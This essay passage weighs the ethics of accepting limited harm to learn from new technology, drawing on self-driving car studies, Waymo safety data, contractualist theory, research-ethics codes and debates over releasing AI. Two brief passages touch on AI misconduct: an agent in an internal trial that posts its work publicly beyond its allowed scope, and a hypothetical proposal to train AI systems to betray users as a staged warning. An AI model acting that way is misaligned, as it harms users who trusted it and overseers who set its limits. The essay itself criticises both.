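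If a high-stakes use of AI has no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut, Zhu and Russell write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." A single hospital or carmaker can follow this advice, but for strong AI it works only if every developer able to build such a system abstains. These models have one learner, so they don't address whether that would happen.

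## Is it right to accept limited harm in order to learn?

Learning theory measures what a learner loses, but when companies and governments learn from AI failures, other people often bear the loss. Uber improved its self-driving system after a test car killed a woman who had never agreed to take part. Even if the damage from such failures stays limited and people learn from them, it may be wrong to accept them in advance.

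### The case for accepting some harm

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can defend accepting early failures in two ways. A limited harm now may prevent a much larger one later. And while a new technology is delayed, people keep suffering harms that it would have prevented.

Researchers have studied this question in most detail for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared two policies. Under one, consumers can use automated cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Under the other, consumers must wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

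*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The estimates depend on the user's assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how traffic and ordinary cars change, so they aren't predictions of the future. In most of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves ran, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the short term than waiting. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

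RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the early scenario also improve, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers.

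A much simpler calculation gives a similar result. The number of lives saved each year is roughly the number of deaths expected without automated cars, times the share of miles those cars drive, times how much safer they are than human drivers. With 40,000 deaths a year and steady growth in the cars' share of miles, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 430,000. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved in the first 15 years. If the early cars stayed just 10 percent safer than people, they would save only 96,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than waiting would. Early release therefore saves more lives in the long run because the cars improve after release, and optimists expect roughly the same of AI in general.

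Kalra and Groves thought waiting could do about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they found implausible. Kalra also warned that a public backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between the two. (RAND discloses that her husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and says this had no influence on the report.)

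### What the cars have done since

The best data comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

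The company made these comparisons itself, but it bases them on reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can check. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. There is also too little data to compare deaths reliably. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 to 90 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

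Even so, these results strongly support the claim that delay leads to more deaths. But they cast doubt on RAND's other premise, because Waymo got them without widespread consumer use, from a fleet of about 3,000 cars that it owns and can update or restrict at any time. A developer may be able to learn most of what it needs from a small release that it controls closely.

### Who bears the risk

Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, uses a thought experiment to explain why the total number of deaths isn't enough to judge whether the cars are acceptable. Suppose every car in the United States became automated tomorrow and road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 were children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that had run red lights. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman expects the public to reject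 this trade and thinks they would have good reason to. He wants cars to meet several separate requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, so that doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

Waymo's figures are partly reassuring, since crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent below the human benchmark, but the published totals don't separate children from adults.

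Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that this number captures everything that matters about a risk. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. That right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to drive. A company that tests a product on people who will never use it can't justify the risk this way.

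Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Different people's complaints aren't added together, so it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

Contractualists disagree about what this means for small risks to many people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses a case where ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being badly injured by a falling aircraft part. We should expect about ten injuries, and the chance that nobody is hurt is less than 1 in 20,000.

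*Contractualism and social risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) defends "ex ante" contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view air travel is acceptable, because a one in a million risk is a smaller burden than giving up flying. "Ex post" contractualists judge the policy by the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer. Losing an arm is much worse than losing the chance to fly, so on their view the victim could reasonably object. But this reasoning would forbid many ordinary activities, which most people find hard to accept.

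Endörfer objects to the ex ante view because, if people can complain only about the one in a million risk, they are owed compensation only for that risk. Suppose an injury calls for $1 million. The airlines could give $1 to each of the ten million people or $1 million to each of the ten victims. Both options cost $10 million, but under the first, someone who lost an arm would get only $1. Endörfer thinks victims are owed compensation for the harm they actually suffer, and that ex post contractualists can explain why. He also argues that the ex post view forbids less than its critics think. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live with.

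Frick's approach seems more workable for a new technology, provided it considers each person's own prospects. Suppose an AI product has an average risk of one in a million because one user in a thousand faces a risk of one in a thousand and everyone else is safe. If the developer knows or could find out who the vulnerable users are, it can't justify the product to them by citing the average.

### An experiment on the public

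In the 1980s Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a kind of experiment on society, since nobody fully knows what a new technology will do until people use it. They concluded that the people affected should give informed consent, as patients do in a medical trial. For cases where engineers can't identify everyone affected, they proposed that the engineers publish the information a rational person would need and get consent from a group that represents people in the same position.

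Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts that new technologies are experiments but doubts that consent can be the main test of whether they are acceptable. A reactor meltdown endangers a whole region, so if everyone there had to agree, any one person could veto the plant, however useful it was. People may also lack the information they need to consent, because some of the risks are still unknown. If a representative group decides by majority vote instead, it is unclear whether those who voted against have consented.

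He instead compared three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, which governs much research in the United States. From these he derived sixteen conditions for introducing a new technology. Several come from medicine, and others from the defenders of trial and error. For example, developers should scale up gradually, as Popper would advise. They should also avoid lock-in, which concerned Collingridge, and avoid weakening society's resilience, which concerned Wildavsky.

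The table compares some of these conditions with what usually happens when a company releases a chatbot.

| Rule for research on people | Van de Poel's version for technology | A typical chatbot release |
|---|---|---|
| Use people only if there is no other way to learn | Use all other reasonable means first | The developer decides how much to test |
| Get each subject's informed consent | Inform people, and get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Users accept terms that few of them read |
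| Let subjects withdraw | The same | Users can stop, but other people affected can't |
| Have an independent committee review the plan | Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Mostly internal review, with some outside testers |
| Stop if the danger becomes too great | Be able and willing to adapt or stop | The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but chooses when |
| Treat and compensate the injured | Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate it | Victims usually have to sue |

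Medical research also has a category of "minimal risk" studies, which get lighter review. Under the Common Rule, a study qualifies if the harm its subjects can expect is no more likely or severe than what they meet in daily life or routine examinations. A similar threshold would make sense for AI. A new email spam filter doesn't need democratic approval, but van de Poel gives no rule for how serious an experiment has to be before it does. He also presents his sixteen conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, so a company could accept them all and still find a reason to set aside the inconvenient ones.

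### When a lesson could justify the harm

Some risky products can be justified even if nobody learns from their failures. If Waymo's cars prevent more injuries than they cause, and don't shift the danger onto someone else, that is a good reason to allow them. The harder cases are those where people accept extra harm in order to learn from it.

Let *H* be the harm expected from a trial and *L* the later harm that its lesson could prevent. Let *n* be the chance that the trial teaches people something they don't know and couldn't learn more safely, and *u* the chance that they record the lesson and use it. The trial is worth its harm only if

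*H* < *n* × *u* × *L*.

If a trial is expected to kill one person and its lesson could save twenty, then with *n* and *u* both at 0.5 the lesson saves five people on average. With *n* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4, it saves only 0.8, fewer than the trial is expected to kill. A company that quotes only *L*, the size of the disaster it hopes to prevent, leaves out *n*, *u* and the expected harm from the trial itself.

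Weighing the harm against the benefit of learning gives three conditions for accepting limited harm: people need the lesson, no safer test would provide it, and they will record it and use it. Fairness adds a fourth condition, that those at risk must benefit or receive compensation, because the total harm and benefit would be the same even if all the harm fell on people who gained nothing.

These four conditions aren't enough. A doctor could meet all of them by secretly infecting ten people with a disease, learning something that no animal test could have shown, saving thousands of patients and paying the ten generously. All three research codes would still forbid this, because the ten people didn't consent. So the people at risk also have to agree or, where that is impossible, a legitimate body has to approve the trial on their behalf and be able to stop it. All of this applies only if the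 harm is bounded. If *H* includes even a small chance of extinction, that outcome would leave nobody to compensate or to use the lesson.

The condition that people use the lesson can be hard to meet, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then moved off too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, one of them just after a student had crossed in front of the car. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would fix the problem.

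Waymo had updated the whole fleet by mid-November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair may still have helped, since the period after it was much longer and people had started watching for violations. But the fault clearly remained, even though the company, the regulator and the school district all knew about it. Waymo could probably also have found the fault with a parked school bus on a closed track, without putting Austin's schoolchildren at risk.

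The company handled two other faults better. When its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it had a repair, according to an NHTSA notice. It also tightened its weather limits after finding that the cars might drive into standing water, according to another NHTSA notice. Medical researchers would recognise this as a stopping rule, because the company paused driving in the dangerous conditions and continued it elsewhere.

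#### A chatbot released to minors

Developers need to know how months of conversation with a chatbot affect teenagers, but they have safer ways to find out than a general release. They could start with adults, or run a smaller study with parents' permission and a psychologist on call. Under the Common Rule, research that offers children no direct benefit generally can't expose them to much more than minimal risk. Some teenagers would probably benefit from a chatbot, so an ethics committee might approve a trial, but it would want to know what happens when a child in the trial talks about suicide.

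Compensation can't help a child who has died, and the lawsuits against chatbot companies show how hard it is for a family even to establish what caused a death.

Recording the lesson may be the hardest part. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among a thousand people from 10 to 10.5 percent. Five more people fall ill, but nobody can tell which five, or even distinguish the rise from chance. Suppose a chatbot raised the rate of serious depression among its teenage users from 10 to 10.5 percent. If it had ten million such users, that would be 50,000 extra cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to compare nearly 60,000 teenagers who use the chatbot with as many who don't. A company that releases the product everywhere at once has no comparison group, so it could cause all 50,000 cases and learn nothing from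 them. Releasing it region by region would at least make it possible to measure the effect.

A general release to minors therefore fails most of the conditions unless the developer has already done the smaller studies and designed the release so that harm can be measured.

#### An agent tested inside a company

A developer has a much stronger case for accepting limited harm when it lets its own staff use a new AI agent. OpenAI's trial of its long-running model in 2026 revealed behaviour that existing tests had missed, and the company used the incidents to create new tests and safeguards. Staff know the system is experimental, they benefit from its work, and their employer can compensate them for lost files or wasted time.

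An internal trial has two weak points. Employees may find it hard to refuse, which is one reason research ethics committees look closely at studies that recruit people who depend on the researcher. The agent may also act outside the company, as OpenAI's model did when it posted its work publicly, and people there have not agreed to the trial. An internal trial is therefore easy to justify only as far as the developer can keep the agent's access internal, and the developer should work out beforehand how it would tell and compensate anyone outside who was harmed.

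### Is it wrong to want a warning shot?

A warning shot is a survivable failure that gives evidence of a larger danger. Some people who worry about AI half hope for one, because they think governments won't act without it. Hoping for such a failure is morally quite different from staging one or permitting one, and those two also differ from each other.

It seems reasonable to hope that if an AI system is going to fail, it fails early and does limited damage, and the hope itself harms nobody. Similarly, someone who suspects a gas leak can hope to smell it early without hoping that there is a leak. But a person who wants to be proved right may start to look forward to the deaths a failure would cause, or overlook evidence that could be gathered with less harm. People could learn the same lesson from a near miss, so that is better to hope for.

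Staging a failure is fine when everyone who could be hurt has agreed, as in a fire drill. Netflix shuts down its own servers at random to check that its service can cope, and bears the consequences if it can't. Laboratory tests that provoke an AI system into misbehaving are also fine, provided researchers report honestly how they set up the tests.

Staging a failure in public would be a different matter. Someone might propose training AI systems to betray their users now and then, so that people stay wary of giving them power. This would harm users who had trusted the product. It would also be poor evidence, since a betrayal that developers built in doesn't show that AI systems develop such tendencies by themselves. When people found out, they would have good reason to doubt later warnings, including real ones.

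Permitting a failure means letting a known, preventable danger cause harm in order to learn from the result. The best-known precedent is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. An AI developer that left a known, dangerous fault in a public product to alarm politicians would be treating its users the same way. If the fault is worth studying, the developer can repair the public version and keep an unrepaired copy in the laboratory.

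A consequentialist could argue that if an accident that killed 1,000 people lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, on average. The weak part of this argument is the assumption that the accident would lower the risk. It might bring about good regulation, but it might also lead to a rushed law aimed at the wrong problem, or convince governments that they need the technology before their rivals get it. Kalra worried that one crash could stop the use of self-driving cars that were saving lives. If an accident is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero and the 1,000 deaths are certain. The person deciding would also already know about the danger and would want the accident in order to persuade others, so they should first try publishing the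 evidence.

### Who has to prove what before release

When nobody knows whether a system is safe, the decision to release it depends on who carries the burden of proof. OpenAI started an argument about this with its 2025 statement on safety, in which it treated its early caution over GPT-2 as excessive and blamed that caution on the old expectation of a sudden jump to AGI.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and took part in the decisions about GPT-2, praised most of the document but objected to this history. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. In his view, this approach did not depend on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that the new account would set a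 standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and companies otherwise keep releasing models, an attitude he called very dangerous for advanced AI.

OpenAI didn't state such a standard, and the same document accepts that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. But Brundage has a point, because if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, the next person who advises caution has to explain why their warning isn't another one. The caution could have been right even though GPT-2 did little harm, just as buying insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns down.

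Others quoted by Nolan went further. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry would be allowed to do it. Drugs and airliners do need approval first, but his claim is too strong, since smartphones and social media reached billions of people without any trial.

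Neither developers nor their critics can meet the full burden of proof, so whichever side bears it will usually lose. A developer would need about three million conversations without serious harm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a chatbot causes such harm in fewer than one conversation in a million. It could hardly collect that many before release. A critic who had to prove that the harm was more frequent would need data on a similar scale and would have no access to the model.

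Hansson explains why the standard of proof should depend on what the evidence is used for. Scientists put the burden on whoever claims that something exists, which keeps unreliable results out of the textbooks. A government that waited for the same level of proof before acting on a suspected poison would let people be poisoned in the meantime. Hansson might check a revolver, find it empty and say that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could sensibly say no even though the evidence hadn't changed, because a mistake would now kill him.

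For a weak system that the developer hosts and can withdraw within a day, it seems fair to allow release after ordinary testing unless somebody has specific evidence of danger. The developer should still have to disclose its test results, because only it has them. The burden of proof should shift towards the developer as the potential harm gets larger or harder to undo, for instance when it plans to publish a model's weights or offer the model to children. Even then, the developer should have to make a good case to an independent reviewer, not prove that nothing can go wrong, because Wildavsky's warning about the steam engine applies to any rule that demands a guarantee. If a system may be strong, a trial release could itself cause the harm in question, so the developer has to make its case without one, and shouldn't release the system if it can't.
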